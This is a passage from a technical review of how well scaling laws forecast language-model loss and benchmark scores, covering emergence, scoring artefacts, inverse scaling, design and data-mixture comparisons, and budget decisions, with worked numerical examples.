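*Pretraining Scaling Laws* (2025) finds a much smaller difference on GSM8K. It compares a law based on compute with one based on likelihood, the probability a model assigns to a reference solution, and measures how often at least one of k attempts is correct. The likelihood law was slightly more accurate for small k and slightly less accurate for large k. The compute law also includes a floor to allow for failures that more compute will never remove. In Krajewski and colleagues' main law, accuracy eventually reaches 100%, although they give a version with a lower ceiling for benchmarks with faulty questions.

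Krajewski and colleagues extended the direct route to other ratios of tokens to parameters by replacing the compute term with one term in parameters (N) and one in tokens (D), as in Hoffmann and colleagues' law. The average error was 1.8 points on held-out runs, which had either more compute or the highest ratio, 160. Another version includes the number of attempts at a programming problem. It was fitted to HumanEval results with up to 32 attempts, and its average error was 2.8 points on results with more attempts or more compute.

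None of these tests extrapolated very far. A factor of 6.7 is much smaller than the model ladders' 190, and it doesn't show which method would be better for a run 1,000 times larger than the pilots. The direct law also needs pilots whose accuracy is above chance, while the first step of a two-step forecast does not. A team with only very small pilots may be able to extrapolate only the soft metric.

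### Learned predictors

All the methods so far assume a particular shape for the curve. Hu and colleagues doubt that any simple family of curves fits every task, and they argue that averaging the loss over tokens discards useful information. They instead treat the forecast as a time-series problem and use a neural network, NeuNeu, to predict a model's later accuracy on a task, partly from its losses on individual tokens. NeuNeu learns which shapes the curve can take from other models' records.

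A more general predictor can also forecast benchmark scores at small scale. *Meta Models* uses TabPFN, the pretrained network for tables that corrected Delphi's loss forecasts. Given the training settings and scores of smaller models from the DataDecide collection, TabPFN predicted the scores of models with 750 million to 1 billion parameters, without any losses or scores from these larger models. Its average error on a ten-task accuracy score was 1.62 points, compared with 3.40 for XGBoost, a standard method that builds many decision trees.

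The predictor still underestimated the strongest 1-billion-parameter models, which matter most to a team using it to choose between data mixtures. Every mixture in the test had also appeared among the smaller models, so the result shows that the predictor can extend known mixtures to a larger size, but not that it can judge a new one. Like fitted curves, learned predictors rely on the target resembling earlier runs, but it is harder to tell which similarities a learned predictor's forecast depends on.

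Better soft metrics may help more than better curves. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) replaces the loss with a weighted combination of token-level quantities, computed on solutions written by human experts. At each token, the method records a quantity such as the rank of the expert's token in the model's list of likely next tokens, and weights it by another, such as how uncertain the model was at that point.

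According to a summary by Patel, one of the researchers, a simple linear model fitted to these metrics on some tasks could rank a varied pool of models on reasoning benchmarks not used in the fit. The average rank correlation with the true order was 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.36 for the ordinary loss. However, the test predicted only the models' ranking, not their scores, and the models already existed. To use such a metric before training, a team would still have to extrapolate it from pilot runs.

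### Where the forecasts have worked

Most of the accurate forecasts are for tasks whose format and scoring rule the team knew in advance. The model ladders predict only multiple-choice tasks in which the evaluator ranks the options by probability. Krajewski and colleagues point out that it isn't obvious which soft metric to use when a model has to write a program or a free answer. OpenAI and Marin found workable metrics for HumanEval, but its automatic tests let a team score thousands of programs easily. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* notes that forecasts would be most valuable for frontier tasks that require human experts or laboratory experiments to score, but those tasks may have too few scored results to fit a second curve.

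The data must also include models that score above chance. Krajewski and colleagues excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance from their fits, because such small differences were mostly noise. They found that extrapolation became reliable only beyond a certain amount of compute, which varied by task. A team needs to know this threshold before it trusts a forecast, but can't find it from pilot runs that all fall below it.

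The training data also has to stay the same. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on C4 instead of their mixture of web text, code and mathematics, scores on code and mathematics fell to chance and did not recover with more compute, up to the largest budget tested, 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Eight of the twelve benchmarks remained more than 10 points above chance, and the same formula fitted them well, but with new constants for each. A forecast made with the old constants would have wrongly predicted that the models trained on C4 could write working programs.

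## Why benchmark scores depart from the forecast

Suppose the answer to a problem takes 20 tokens, and the evaluator counts it as right only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p²⁰. As p rises from 0.80 to 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, this exact-match score rises from 1% to 12%, 36% and 82%.

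The table below shows how this could look in a scaling experiment. It assumes that the loss per answer token halves with every tenfold increase in compute, which is a power law with an exponent of 0.30 and no floor.

| Compute, relative to the smallest run | Loss per token | Probability per token | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 1.8% |
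| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.025 | 0.98 | 61% |

On a test with 1,000 questions, the second run has about a 71% chance of getting none right. Someone looking only at the scores would probably see zeros for the first two runs and then a sudden rise, even though the loss falls along a straight line on log-log axes.

A team that measured the loss on the answer tokens could predict this rise, because −ln(exact match) is 20 times the loss per token. But this assumes that errors are independent, and real errors tend to cluster. A model that has learned the method may get all 20 tokens right, and one that hasn't may get most of them wrong. With p at 0.90 and about the same average loss, the score could range from 12%, if the errors are independent, to 90%, if the 20 tokens are always right or wrong together.

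### The dispute over emergence

In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which are absent in smaller models and appear in larger ones. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, a model performs no better than random on such a task until it reaches a certain scale, and then does much better. Examples include multi-step reasoning and some coding tasks. If abilities appear this way, a team whose small pilot models all score at chance has no trend from which to predict a larger model's score.

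Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the scoring rule often creates the jump, as in the exact-match example. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that they replotted the results with continuous metrics and found mostly smooth improvement, though they allowed that some real discontinuities could exist. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they argued only that if an ability counts as emergent because nobody could predict it, and a different metric makes it predictable, then the emergence was a mirage. They weren't telling people to abandon exact match.

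If a score jumps under one metric but rises smoothly under another, that is good evidence that the jump need not come from a sudden change inside the model. It is weaker evidence that scores can be forecast, because researchers chose the smooth metric after the largest models already existed. A forecaster has to choose the metric beforehand and then convert the predicted value into the score that matters to users. A program with one wrong token in 20 may not run at all, even though a per-token metric gives it 95% of the credit.

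Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argued in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that some jumps in benchmark scores remain when the metric changes. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. On eight of these, scores improved from the start as the pretraining loss fell. On MMLU, GSM8K, a Chinese translation of GSM8K and the Chinese exam questions of C-Eval, all three models scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

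For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues also plotted two continuous metrics. The probability of the correct answer stayed flat until about the same loss. The other metric, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. It fell earlier, but they argue that this drop didn't reflect learning. A model that always gives option A a probability of 1 scores 1.5 on a balanced four-option test, while one that always gives each option 0.25 scores 0.75, even though neither model's answers depend on the questions.

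They make the same objection to the Brier scores in the 2023 paper. They estimate that only the largest model there beat uniform guessing, so the smooth improvement among the smaller ones would be little evidence of ability. This estimate depends on their guess about how the 2023 paper normalised its scores.

Du and colleagues' case for a threshold is strongest for MMLU and C-Eval. GSM8K counts only exact answers, and they didn't plot a continuous metric for it, so its threshold could result from exact-match scoring.

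They also trained another 28 models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and up to 500 billion tokens. The largest run used about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, but all 28 models scored close to chance on the same four benchmarks. A team with only these pilots could have fitted an excellent scaling law for loss and still been unable to predict when the scores would start to rise.

A loss forecast becomes useful again once a team knows the loss threshold at which its benchmark score starts to improve. Suppose a team's loss follows the invented law L = 1.7 + 1.5 x^(−0.15), with x in units of 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the threshold is 2.2. The score should then start to improve at about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. If the true losses are 0.02 nats higher than the forecast, this will happen at about 2.0 × 10²¹ FLOP instead. But a threshold of 2.2 applies only to Du and colleagues' data and tokeniser, so another team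 would have to find its own.

Some sudden changes may depend on the random seed as well as scale. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes cases in which runs that differ only in their seed fall into two clusters. Suppose half the runs at some budget score 25% and the other half 65%. The average, 45%, may rise smoothly with compute as more runs land in the upper cluster, but no single run scores near 45%. A developer who can do only one run at the target budget needs to know the chance of landing in each cluster, which a forecast of the average doesn't provide.

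### Wrong options in multiple-choice tests

A multiple-choice score also depends on the probability the model assigns to the wrong options. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right option from 0.02 to 0.06 and the probability of a plausible wrong option from 0.01 to 0.08. The loss on the right answer falls by 1.1 nats, but the model's answer changes from right to wrong. Both probabilities can rise because a better model learns what kind of answer fits the question before it learns which answer is correct.

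Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how much predictability this costs. They tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and followed the calculation of each score:

1. The evaluator computes the log-probability of the right option, among everything the model could have written.
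2. It converts this into a probability.
3. It divides that by the total probability of all the listed options.
4. It marks the question as right if the right option has the largest share.

For each question, the researchers measured the correlation between training compute and the result at each stage. On ARC Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 with the log-probability. Dividing the probability by the total for the listed options reduced this to 40%, and converting the shares into right-or-wrong marks reduced it further. Replacing accuracy with the Brier score, which the 2023 paper had used to smooth trends, didn't restore the correlation lost in the division.

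If the right option has more than half of the total probability on the options, the model must choose it. Below that, the outcome depends on how the rest is divided. With 40% on the right option of four, the model is correct if the other three have 20% each, and wrong if one of them has the whole 60%. Schaeffer and colleagues found that questions with the same probability on the right option differed by several orders of magnitude in the probability on wrong ones. They argue that these differences don't cancel when averaged over the benchmark, because the result on each question depends on whether one particular wrong option has more probability than the right one. A better forecast might extrapolate the probability of every wrong option on every question separately. The researchers found some encouraging correlations but didn't show that such extrapolation works.

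The result explains why accuracy is harder to predict than the loss on the right answer, but it doesn't measure how far off an actual forecast would be. Each question is marked right or wrong, so the score on one question can correlate poorly with compute even if the average over 1,000 questions rises steadily. The model ladders described earlier predicted accuracy to within 2 points on four multiple-choice tasks without forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options.

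Some of the difficulty comes from the prompt. MMLU questions usually label the answer options with letters, and the evaluator compares the probabilities the model assigns to those letters. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested three formats on models trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP.

| Format | Share of variation in loss that compute explains | Highest accuracy |
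|---|---|---|
| Options listed, letters scored | 28% | 82.0% |
| No options listed, full text of the answer scored | 68% | 57.7% |
| Options listed, letter and text scored together | 61% | 81.3% |

With the last format, MMLU loss fell smoothly as compute grew. A single sigmoid then related that loss to accuracy, both for the team's own models and for the held-out Llama 3, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 models. Held and colleagues conclude that erratic trends come largely from evaluation choices. The threshold that Du and colleagues found on MMLU may therefore be partly due to the use of letters to label the answers. A small model might assign the correct answer a higher probability than the others without being able to match it to its letter. Nobody has tested this explanation on Du and colleagues' models, and it could not account for the result on GSM8K, which has no answer options.

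### How many tasks scale regularly

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, tried to measure how common irregular trends are. (Lourie and Cho also worked on *Small-Scale Experiments*, the 2026 study of hyperparameter tuning.) They went back to 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested their models in 2024, and plotted each task's score against the loss on held-out text. They called the scaling predictable if the points lay close to the curve

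score = a · e^(cL) + b

where L is the loss and a, b and c are constants. The score is then a straight line when plotted against e^(cL), which makes it easy to extend.

Lourie, Hu and Cho found that only 18 of 46 tasks, or 39%, fitted the forecast. The other 28 fell into five groups. As the loss improved, the score got worse on some tasks, changed direction on others, followed a very noisy trend on a third group, and showed no clear trend on a fourth. On the fifth, the score stayed flat and then rose along a sigmoid, a pattern they call breakthrough scaling.

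The 39% figure is the share of tasks whose existing results fit a particular curve. It is not a success rate for benchmark forecasts, because the study made none. A task that fits the curve well could still depart from it at larger scale, and a task that fails the test could still be predictable by another method. The breakthrough group, for example, follows a sigmoid, which is the curve that a two-step forecast uses. The figure is also not evidence against the scaling law for loss, because the study plotted every result with loss on the horizontal axis.

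The 46 tasks aren't a random sample of everything people want language models to do. Gadre and colleagues' models had at most 6.9 billion parameters, so some tasks may have looked trendless because they were too hard for all of them. Lourie, Hu and Cho give no numerical cut-off for a close fit, so another researcher might sort the borderline tasks differently. They limit their finding to current practice and expect that better methods could improve it.

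Averaging over tasks can also give a clearer trend than most individual tasks do, as Gadre and colleagues found. If forecasts for 46 tasks each have an independent error of 5 points, the error in their average is about 0.7 points. Errors with a common cause, such as a misjudged dataset, would not cancel this way.

A bigger worry for forecasters is that the relationship between loss and benchmark score can easily change with the text used to measure loss. When Lourie, Hu and Cho measured loss on the dataset C4, models trained on C4 and models trained on another dataset, RedPajama, followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured loss on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models appeared much better at any given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models did better at a given loss when it was measured on C4, but the C4 models did better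 when it was measured on code.

A likely reason is that RedPajama contains far more code than C4. A model trained on C4 needs to be stronger in other ways to reach the same loss on code, so it looks better when models are compared at equal code loss. Since the models stay the same and only the text used to measure loss changes, someone comparing two training datasets could make either one look better by choosing that text.

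Whether scores follow a trend can also depend on the test setup and the models used. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared Gadre and colleagues' results with those of the DataDecide models on tasks both teams had used. On CommonsenseQA, the scores changed direction in Gadre and colleagues' results but followed a clean trend in DataDecide's. The two teams used different models, prompts and numbers of answer options, so it isn't clear which difference was responsible. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the DataDecide models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range. The trend was clearer in Gadre and colleagues' wider range of models.

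Software bugs can also make scores depart from the forecast. An early version of the software that Gadre and colleagues used contained wrong answers for a test called SIQA, so Lourie, Hu and Cho left that test out. A forecaster who didn't know about the error might have spent a long time looking in the models for the cause.

These results conflict with the successful forecasts less than the paper's title suggests. Krajewski and colleagues got their average error of 2 points on benchmarks where they had excluded runs close to chance, and Held and colleagues changed the prompt until the trend became smooth. Both teams checked that a task scaled regularly in their own setting before relying on it, as Lourie, Hu and Cho recommend. The 39% is roughly what happened on a broad collection of tasks without that preparation. A developer choosing an untested benchmark shouldn't assume that it will scale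 as regularly as the ones in published successes.

### When larger models do worse

In inverse scaling, scores fall as models get larger. Held and colleagues regard it as rare, but it is a serious problem for a forecast because the fitted curve may slope in the wrong direction.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* warns that some capabilities remain hard to predict, and gives the hindsight neglect task as an example. The task came from a public competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The model reads about a bet and has to judge whether taking it was a good decision. The correct judgement depends on the odds and the stakes, not on the outcome. Someone who takes a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100, hoping to win $5, has made a bad decision even if they win.

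In one benchmark, a model must judge whether a bet was worth taking, given its odds. In the worked examples before each question, good bets win and bad bets lose, but the question describes a bet whose outcome doesn't match its odds. A model that copies the pattern in the examples will judge the bet by its outcome and answer incorrectly. Accuracy fell across OpenAI's earlier models as they became more capable, but GPT-4 answered almost every question correctly.

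One plausible explanation is that two skills develop at different scales. Models may get better at spotting the misleading pattern when they are somewhat larger, but may need to be much larger before they can calculate the value of the bet and prefer that answer. A team with enough of the smaller models could have fitted the decline quite precisely and wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would do worse still. A formula with a break can describe the reversal afterwards, but the team could not have worked out from the earlier scores where to put the break.

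The comparison involved models from different generations, so it doesn't isolate the effect of scale. It is still a fair example of the problem developers face, because a new flagship model usually differs from its predecessors in more than compute.

A score that has risen smoothly over the pilot range may also start to fall, as happened on some tasks in Lourie, Hu and Cho's sample. A team can partly guard against this by looking at individual wrong answers in the pilots. If larger models make a particular mistake more often, the average score could start to fall once that mistake becomes common enough.

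### Equal loss and equal capability

Most of these failures concern the shape of the curve from loss to score. Forecasting would still be much easier if all models shared one curve, so that any two with the same loss had the same capabilities. There is good evidence that models do share a curve when the training data stays the same.

In Du and colleagues' experiments, the scores of the 1.5-billion, 6-billion and 32-billion-parameter models fell on one curve when plotted against loss, but not when plotted against compute. The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996 on TriviaQA, where −1 would mean that a lower loss always came with a higher score, and −0.80 on MMLU, where many checkpoints still scored at chance level. The published results of Meta's first LLaMA models show the same pattern, except that early in training the 65-billion-parameter model did worse than smaller models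 at the same loss, possibly because of how Meta smoothed the curves.

All of Du and colleagues' own models had a similar design. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range of designs and found that the pretraining data determines how loss on one text relates to loss on another or on a task. Model size, optimiser settings, the tokeniser and a switch from Transformers such as Llama to Mamba all had little effect. Mamba is a state-space model, which processes text through a running summary instead of comparing each token with earlier ones. In a small check for *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues found that their pre-norm and post-norm Transformers followed a common trend between loss and accuracy on a few easy tasks, such as the simpler ARC science questions.

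"Little effect" still allows for some effect, and two models with equal average scores may fail on different questions. Equal scores may also diverge after further training. Du and colleagues cite work by Tay and colleagues in which models with equal pretraining loss but different architectures performed differently after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a task.

Within these limits, the correspondence lets a team compare two architectures without forecasting any benchmark. If one reaches every loss with less compute than the other, it should also reach every capability with less compute. Lourie and colleagues rely on this when they recommend pre-norm. The comparison works even for abilities that nobody knows how to predict, because it ranks the designs by the compute they need without predicting what either can do with a given amount.

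Models trained on different data can have the same loss but different benchmark scores, as the HellaSwag and CoQA results show. Loss is otherwise the best substitute for a benchmark score, but a team choosing between datasets can't use it that way and has to rely on benchmark forecasts despite their problems.

*Loss-to-loss prediction* repairs part of this. Suppose a team has an accurate scaling law for models trained on dataset A and wants to switch to dataset B. If the excess loss follows a power law in both cases, then:

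L_A − E_A = a · C^(−α) and L_B − E_B = b · C^(−β)

Solving the first equation for C and substituting it into the second gives:

L_B − E_B = K · (L_A − E_A)^(β/α), where K = b · a^(−β/α)

The two excess losses also form a straight line when plotted against each other on log-log axes. With α = 0.15 and β = 0.12, halving the excess loss on A corresponds to a 43% cut on B. The team can train a few models on B at budgets it has already used for A, fit the line, and use the existing law for A to extend it to larger budgets. The same algebra relates one set of models' losses on two tests, such as general web text and benchmark answers.

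Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models of different sizes and designs can share one line if they had the same training data, which makes this kind of relation easier to fit. But the team has to fit a new line for each new dataset. The line also only predicts a loss, so the team still needs the second curve of a two-step forecast to convert that loss into an accuracy.

That second curve holds more reliably across datasets when it uses the benchmark's own loss instead of general text loss. Loss on MMLU answers reflects what a model learned about MMLU from its training dataset, while loss on code or web pages may not. This probably explains why Held and colleagues could use a single sigmoid for models from several companies, whereas Gadre and colleagues found different curves for models trained on just two datasets.

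### Gains that an average hides

A forecast that is accurate for a benchmark's average score can be badly wrong for individual subjects. Suppose a benchmark has two subjects of equal size, whose excess losses are x^(−0.2) and x^(−0.1). A team measures only the average loss, at x = 1 and x = 100, and extends a straight line through those two points on a log-log plot to x = 10,000.

| | x = 1 | x = 100 | x = 10,000 |
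|---|---|---|---|
| Faster subject | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Slower subject | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| True average | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Forecast from the average | | | 0.26 |

The forecast is only 5% too low for the average, but if applied to each subject separately, it would be 67% too high for one and 33% too low for the other.

Held and colleagues call the comparison between such parts a *relative scaling law*. They divide the loss on one part by the loss on a baseline and fit a power law to the ratio:

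G(C) = γ · C^Δ

Here γ sets the size of the initial gap. As compute grows, the gap narrows if Δ is negative and widens if Δ is positive. These laws were fitted to 255 models, 85 trained on each of three datasets.

On MMLU, the gaps between subjects mostly closed as compute increased. With the Nemotron-CC dataset, the loss on science and mathematics questions fell from 2.45 at 10¹⁸ FLOP to 1.56 at 10²⁰. The loss on humanities questions started much higher, at 3.16, but fell to about 1.61 over the same range. Someone looking only at the smallest models would have expected a large model to be much weaker in the humanities.

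As models scale, their loss falls at different rates on different regional varieties of English. Held and colleagues measured loss on comparable samples of written English from different countries. Loss fell on all of them with scale, but each tenfold increase in compute widened the gap between Nigerian and American English by 0.3% to 0.8%, and the gap between Sri Lankan and American English by 0.5% to 0.9%. The gap for Canadian English narrowed. With one training dataset, models did worse on Singaporean than on Nigerian English below about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and better above it. A developer who used small models to decide which of the two needed more data would have chosen the wrong one for a larger model.

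These laws have no floor, which makes the slopes harder to interpret. Suppose the losses on two varieties are 1.2 and 1.3, with floors of 0.8 and 0.9. If the loss above the floor halves from 0.4 to 0.2 on both, the losses become 1.0 and 1.1. The model has improved equally on both varieties, but the gap has grown from 8% to 10% of the lower loss. Differences in the floor could therefore produce some of the divergence. They probably don't explain all of it, because the slopes correlate strongly (about 0.83) with the number of English speakers online in each country when the samples were collected, and so presumably with how much of each variety is in the training data.

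The gaps also depended on how Held and colleagues used their compute. When they gave a small model more training tokens, performance improved on every variety and the gaps barely changed. Making the model larger without adding tokens changed the gaps much as in the compute-optimal runs. An over-trained model could therefore have a different balance of strengths from a compute-optimal one, even if a forecast predicts the same average loss for both.

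## What a loss forecast supports in practice

A team choosing between two designs usually needs only a forecast of loss, which premises 1 to 3 cover. Approving a $270 million training run, or judging whether the finished model will be safe to release, also depends on premise 4, that capability is a known function of loss, and on what the developer does to the model after pretraining. The safety judgment requires more from the forecast than the approval does.

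### Choosing the size and the design

A loss forecast is most useful for dividing a fixed compute budget between parameters and tokens. This use depends only on the first three premises, and a moderate error in the split raises loss only slightly because loss is nearly flat around the best split. A forecast can still save a lot of compute when common practice is far from that split. Kaplan and colleagues assumed that researchers typically trained a model until its loss was within 2% of the lowest it could reach. They calculated that a model 2.7 times as large, stopped about 10% above its own limit, would reach the same loss with 65% less compute.

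Their rule for how fast models should grow was later overturned by Hoffmann and colleagues. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that this correction cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and by a factor of 4 at the scale of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model from 2022.

These factors are called *compute-equivalent gains*. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain as a function f(C), where the new method needs compute C/f(C) to match the old method's performance at compute C. With a gain of 1.75, the new method needs 57% of the old one's compute.

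Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes how a developer uses this measure from day to day. The company was building a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion active parameters and about a trillion in total. It tested proposed changes on a *scaling ladder*, a series of smaller models with the same proportions, starting at 365 million active parameters:

1. Train the current design at several sizes, with the same number of tokens per active parameter at each.
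2. Fit a power law with a floor, L = E + A · C^(−α), to the losses.
3. Train the candidate design on the same ladder.
4. For each candidate run, work out how much compute the current design would need to reach the same loss, and divide by the compute the candidate used.

If the candidate used compute C′ and reached loss L′, the last step gives:

gain = (1/C′) · (A/(L′ − E))^(1/α)

Under the invented law, L = 1.7 + 1.5 x^(−0.15), the current design has a loss of 2.452 nats at x = 100. If a candidate reaches 2.430 with the same compute, the current design would need x = 122, or 22% more compute, to match it. However, this difference of 0.022 nats is about as large as the variation between random seeds that Kaplan and colleagues estimated.

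Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar ladder and treats any change in compute efficiency of less than 5% as noise. On the invented curve, 5% corresponds to only 0.0055 nats at x = 100, so a threshold this low requires much less noisy measurements than Kaplan and colleagues had. Reflection AI also found little signal in models with fewer than 0.5 billion active parameters.

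Comparing two designs is easier than forecasting the loss of either one, because errors common to both forecasts cancel. If the fitted curves for both designs are 0.03 nats too low at the target, the better design still has the lower predicted loss. Only errors that differ between the designs can reverse the ranking.

A design that saves FLOP may not save money, because it can take longer to train. Microsoft AI compared its own layout, which alternates expert layers with ordinary dense ones, with a design that has experts in every layer. One version with experts in every layer had a gain of 1.03 in FLOP but only 0.82 in training time on the company's processors, where a gain below 1 means it did worse than the alternating layout. Microsoft AI kept the alternating layout. It still usually compares designs in FLOP, because engineers have had years to speed up established designs, and a comparison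 by time could reject a good new design whose code has not been optimised.

Increasing the number of experts per layer from 256 to 512 gave a gain of about 1.19, and 1,024 experts gave about 1.35. The company chose 512 to balance the model's quality against the cost of training and running it.

### When a small-scale advantage disappears

A compute-equivalent gain can change with scale. Suppose the current design follows the invented law, and a candidate design follows L = 1.7 + 1.4 x^(−0.14), which has the same floor, a smaller amplitude and a slightly smaller exponent.

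| x | Current design's loss | Candidate's loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.200 | 3.100 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 2.762 | 2.714 | 1.36 |
| 100 | 2.452 | 2.435 | 1.17 |
| 1,000 | 2.232 | 2.232 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 1.967 | 1.979 | 0.74 |

A team that tested the candidate only at x = 1 would see a 58% gain and adopt it. At x = 100,000, the candidate would need 36% more compute than the old design to reach the same loss. The team could get some warning from the ladder, because the gain shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in compute. Microsoft AI reports that the benefits of new designs and datasets often shrink this way, so it looks for gains that persist up the ladder.

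Microsoft AI's clearest example of a reversal involved training data. For an earlier generation of models, it prepared one mixture that was about half code and another with much more science and mathematics. At 5 billion active parameters, the science-heavy mixture gave a lower loss on held-out science text, as intended. Microsoft AI then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mixture for about 20 trillion tokens. The science-heavy model was ahead early in training, but the loss curves crossed about halfway through, and the code-heavy model finished with the lower loss on science text.

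Microsoft AI suspects two sources of good but repetitive science text, which made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the other. A small model may still be learning from such text when a larger one has learned all it can from it. This is plausible, but the company doesn't report repeating the large runs without those two sources.

The problem may not show up in small runs because they repeat less of their data than the target run does. Both companies therefore shrink the available data along with the pilot run, so that every pilot repeats each source about as often as the target run will. This makes the comparison fairer, but Liu and colleagues found that larger models still lose more from the same amount of repetition.

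The final run can also differ from the ladder in its ratio of tokens to parameters. Microsoft AI did most of its architecture tests at 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, while the final pretraining run used about 860. Choosing a design from those tests assumes that designs rank the same at both ratios. Gains from separate changes may also overlap, so two changes that each give 10% may give less than 21% together. Reflection AI periodically combined many accepted changes in a larger run and used the result as its new baseline. It reports that the final model, with 23 billion active parameters, matched the performance predicted from the ladder.

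### Choosing the training data

Comparing datasets also requires premise 4, because models trained on different data can have the same loss but different abilities. Developers must decide which abilities they want before they can rank the data. Microsoft AI combines the losses from nearly 40 private test sets into one number, weighting code at 50%, mathematics and other technical subjects at 17.5% each, general knowledge at 10% and languages other than English at 5%. Another company with different customers could run the same experiments and reasonably choose a different mixture.

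*DataDecide* tested how often small training runs correctly predict which of two datasets is better for a larger model. Its researchers, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets. They used three random seeds for each combination and trained every model on 100 tokens per parameter. For each of the 300 pairs of datasets, they checked whether the one that looked better at small scale also gave the higher average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks at 1 billion parameters.

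Results from models with 150 million parameters, which take about 2% of the compute of the largest, correctly predicted the better dataset in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several sizes and extrapolating them, but none predicted the better dataset more often for the same compute than ranking the datasets at one size.

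This is surprising, because a fitted curve can predict a crossover that a ranking at one size would miss. But fitting a curve also adds errors, and these can do more harm than missed crossovers if only a few pairs of true curves cross between the small size and the target. The fitted trends often did cross, although the researchers note that real crossovers are hard to tell from noise. For most tasks at 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation of scores between seeds was as high as 2 percentage points for some datasets.

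An accuracy of 80% leaves about 60 pairs in the wrong order. Many of these errors may matter little, because the measure counts every pair equally and small experiments are most likely to confuse datasets of nearly equal quality. But a developer who wants the single best of 25 datasets has to get many comparisons right at once.

How predictable dataset rankings are depends heavily on the benchmark and metric. Rankings on ARC Easy were predictable with very little compute, while those on BoolQ were hardly predictable. On HumanEval and a similar benchmark, MBPP, small models scored too low for their accuracy to be useful. Ranking the datasets instead by the probability that small models gave to correct programs raised decision accuracy from near chance to about 80%. The same change didn't help on two mathematics benchmarks.

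The largest models in *DataDecide* used about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, while the $270 million target run would use about 170,000 times as much. Microsoft AI's reversal shows that rankings can still change at much larger scales. After that reversal, the company trained models on its most promising mixtures again with about 2.8 times the compute and checked that the winner stayed the same. This check is sensible, but the increase in scale is small compared with the increase from its mixing experiments, which used models of up to 4 billion active parameters, to a final model with 35 billion.

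### Watching a run

During the target run, the team can compare the loss with the forecast and stop early if the comparison reveals a fault. Stopping a $270 million run when it is 10% complete saves $243 million.

This use depends on premises 1 to 3 and on the assumption that the target run's loss curve has the same shape as the pilots' curves when plotted against the fraction of training completed. The scaling law predicts the loss at the end of a run, after the learning rate has decayed. Partway through, the loss will usually be higher than the law predicts for the compute used so far, even if nothing is wrong. The team therefore needs a forecast of the whole curve, which it can get from the pilots' curves if the assumption holds.

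A gap between the forecast and the measured loss shows that something differs from the pilot runs, but many causes can produce the same gap, so the team has to look elsewhere to find the right one. The learning rate may be too high, a processor may be making numerical errors, a batch of documents may be corrupt, or the run may be fine and the forecast wrong. A gap that opens suddenly suggests an event in the run, while one that grows slowly from the start could equally come from a wrong exponent in the forecast.

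In Microsoft AI's main run, the loss spiked several times early in training and recovered each time without intervention. The company found from its detailed logs that the spikes mostly affected code and occurred when the model was sending too many tokens to a few of its experts. It could not have learned either fact from the average loss alone.

A loss below the forecast can also be a sign that copies of the test text have leaked into the training data and the model is reciting them. Microsoft AI checked for a similar problem before *mid-training*, a later phase of training on selected data. For each source, it measured how much of the recent improvement came from tokens that the model already predicted with near certainty. A high share suggested that the model was memorising the source or that the text was very repetitive, so the company limited how often mid-training could repeat that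 source.

A run that trails one using a different data mixture may still finish ahead, so the gap alone doesn't justify stopping it. Of Microsoft AI's two 23-billion-parameter models, the one that finished better was behind on science text during the first half of training.

### Approving the budget

To approve a run, a developer has to know what a lower loss is worth. The target run, with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, costs $270 million, and a run with a tenth of the compute costs $27 million. Using Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants, the larger run's predicted loss is about 0.04 nats lower. The extra $243 million therefore raises the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to correct tokens by about 4%.

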